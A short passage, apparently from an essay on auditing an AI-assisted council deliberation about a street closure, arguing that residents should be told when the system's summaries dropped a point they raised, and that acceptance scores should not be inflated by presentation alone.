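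High acceptance of an unsound process is the hardest case to act on, because nobody is complaining. Suppose the audit finds that the system dropped the delivery times from the shopkeeper's page, but he and his neighbours all rated the process as fair. They accepted the decision believing that the group had considered those times, so they are entitled to reconsider it once they know it hadn't. This holds even though telling them will probably lower their ratings, and the council may be tempted to fix the fault quietly before the next deliberation.

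When a sound process gets low acceptance scores, the council may be tempted to try to raise them with a warmer letter or a moving set of recordings, without changing anything the losing side objects to. If the woman with the carer rejects the closure on principle, the council can still adopt it, but it should record that she rejects it and why.

With only one street, the council can't run the statistical test, because two losers' ratings are too few to establish a margin. It would have to rely on trials elsewhere for evidence about acceptance. But auditing the summaries is easier with five residents than with five hundred. An official can compare the five pages with the draft, list every missing point, and ask the shopkeeper and the woman whether the list is complete.
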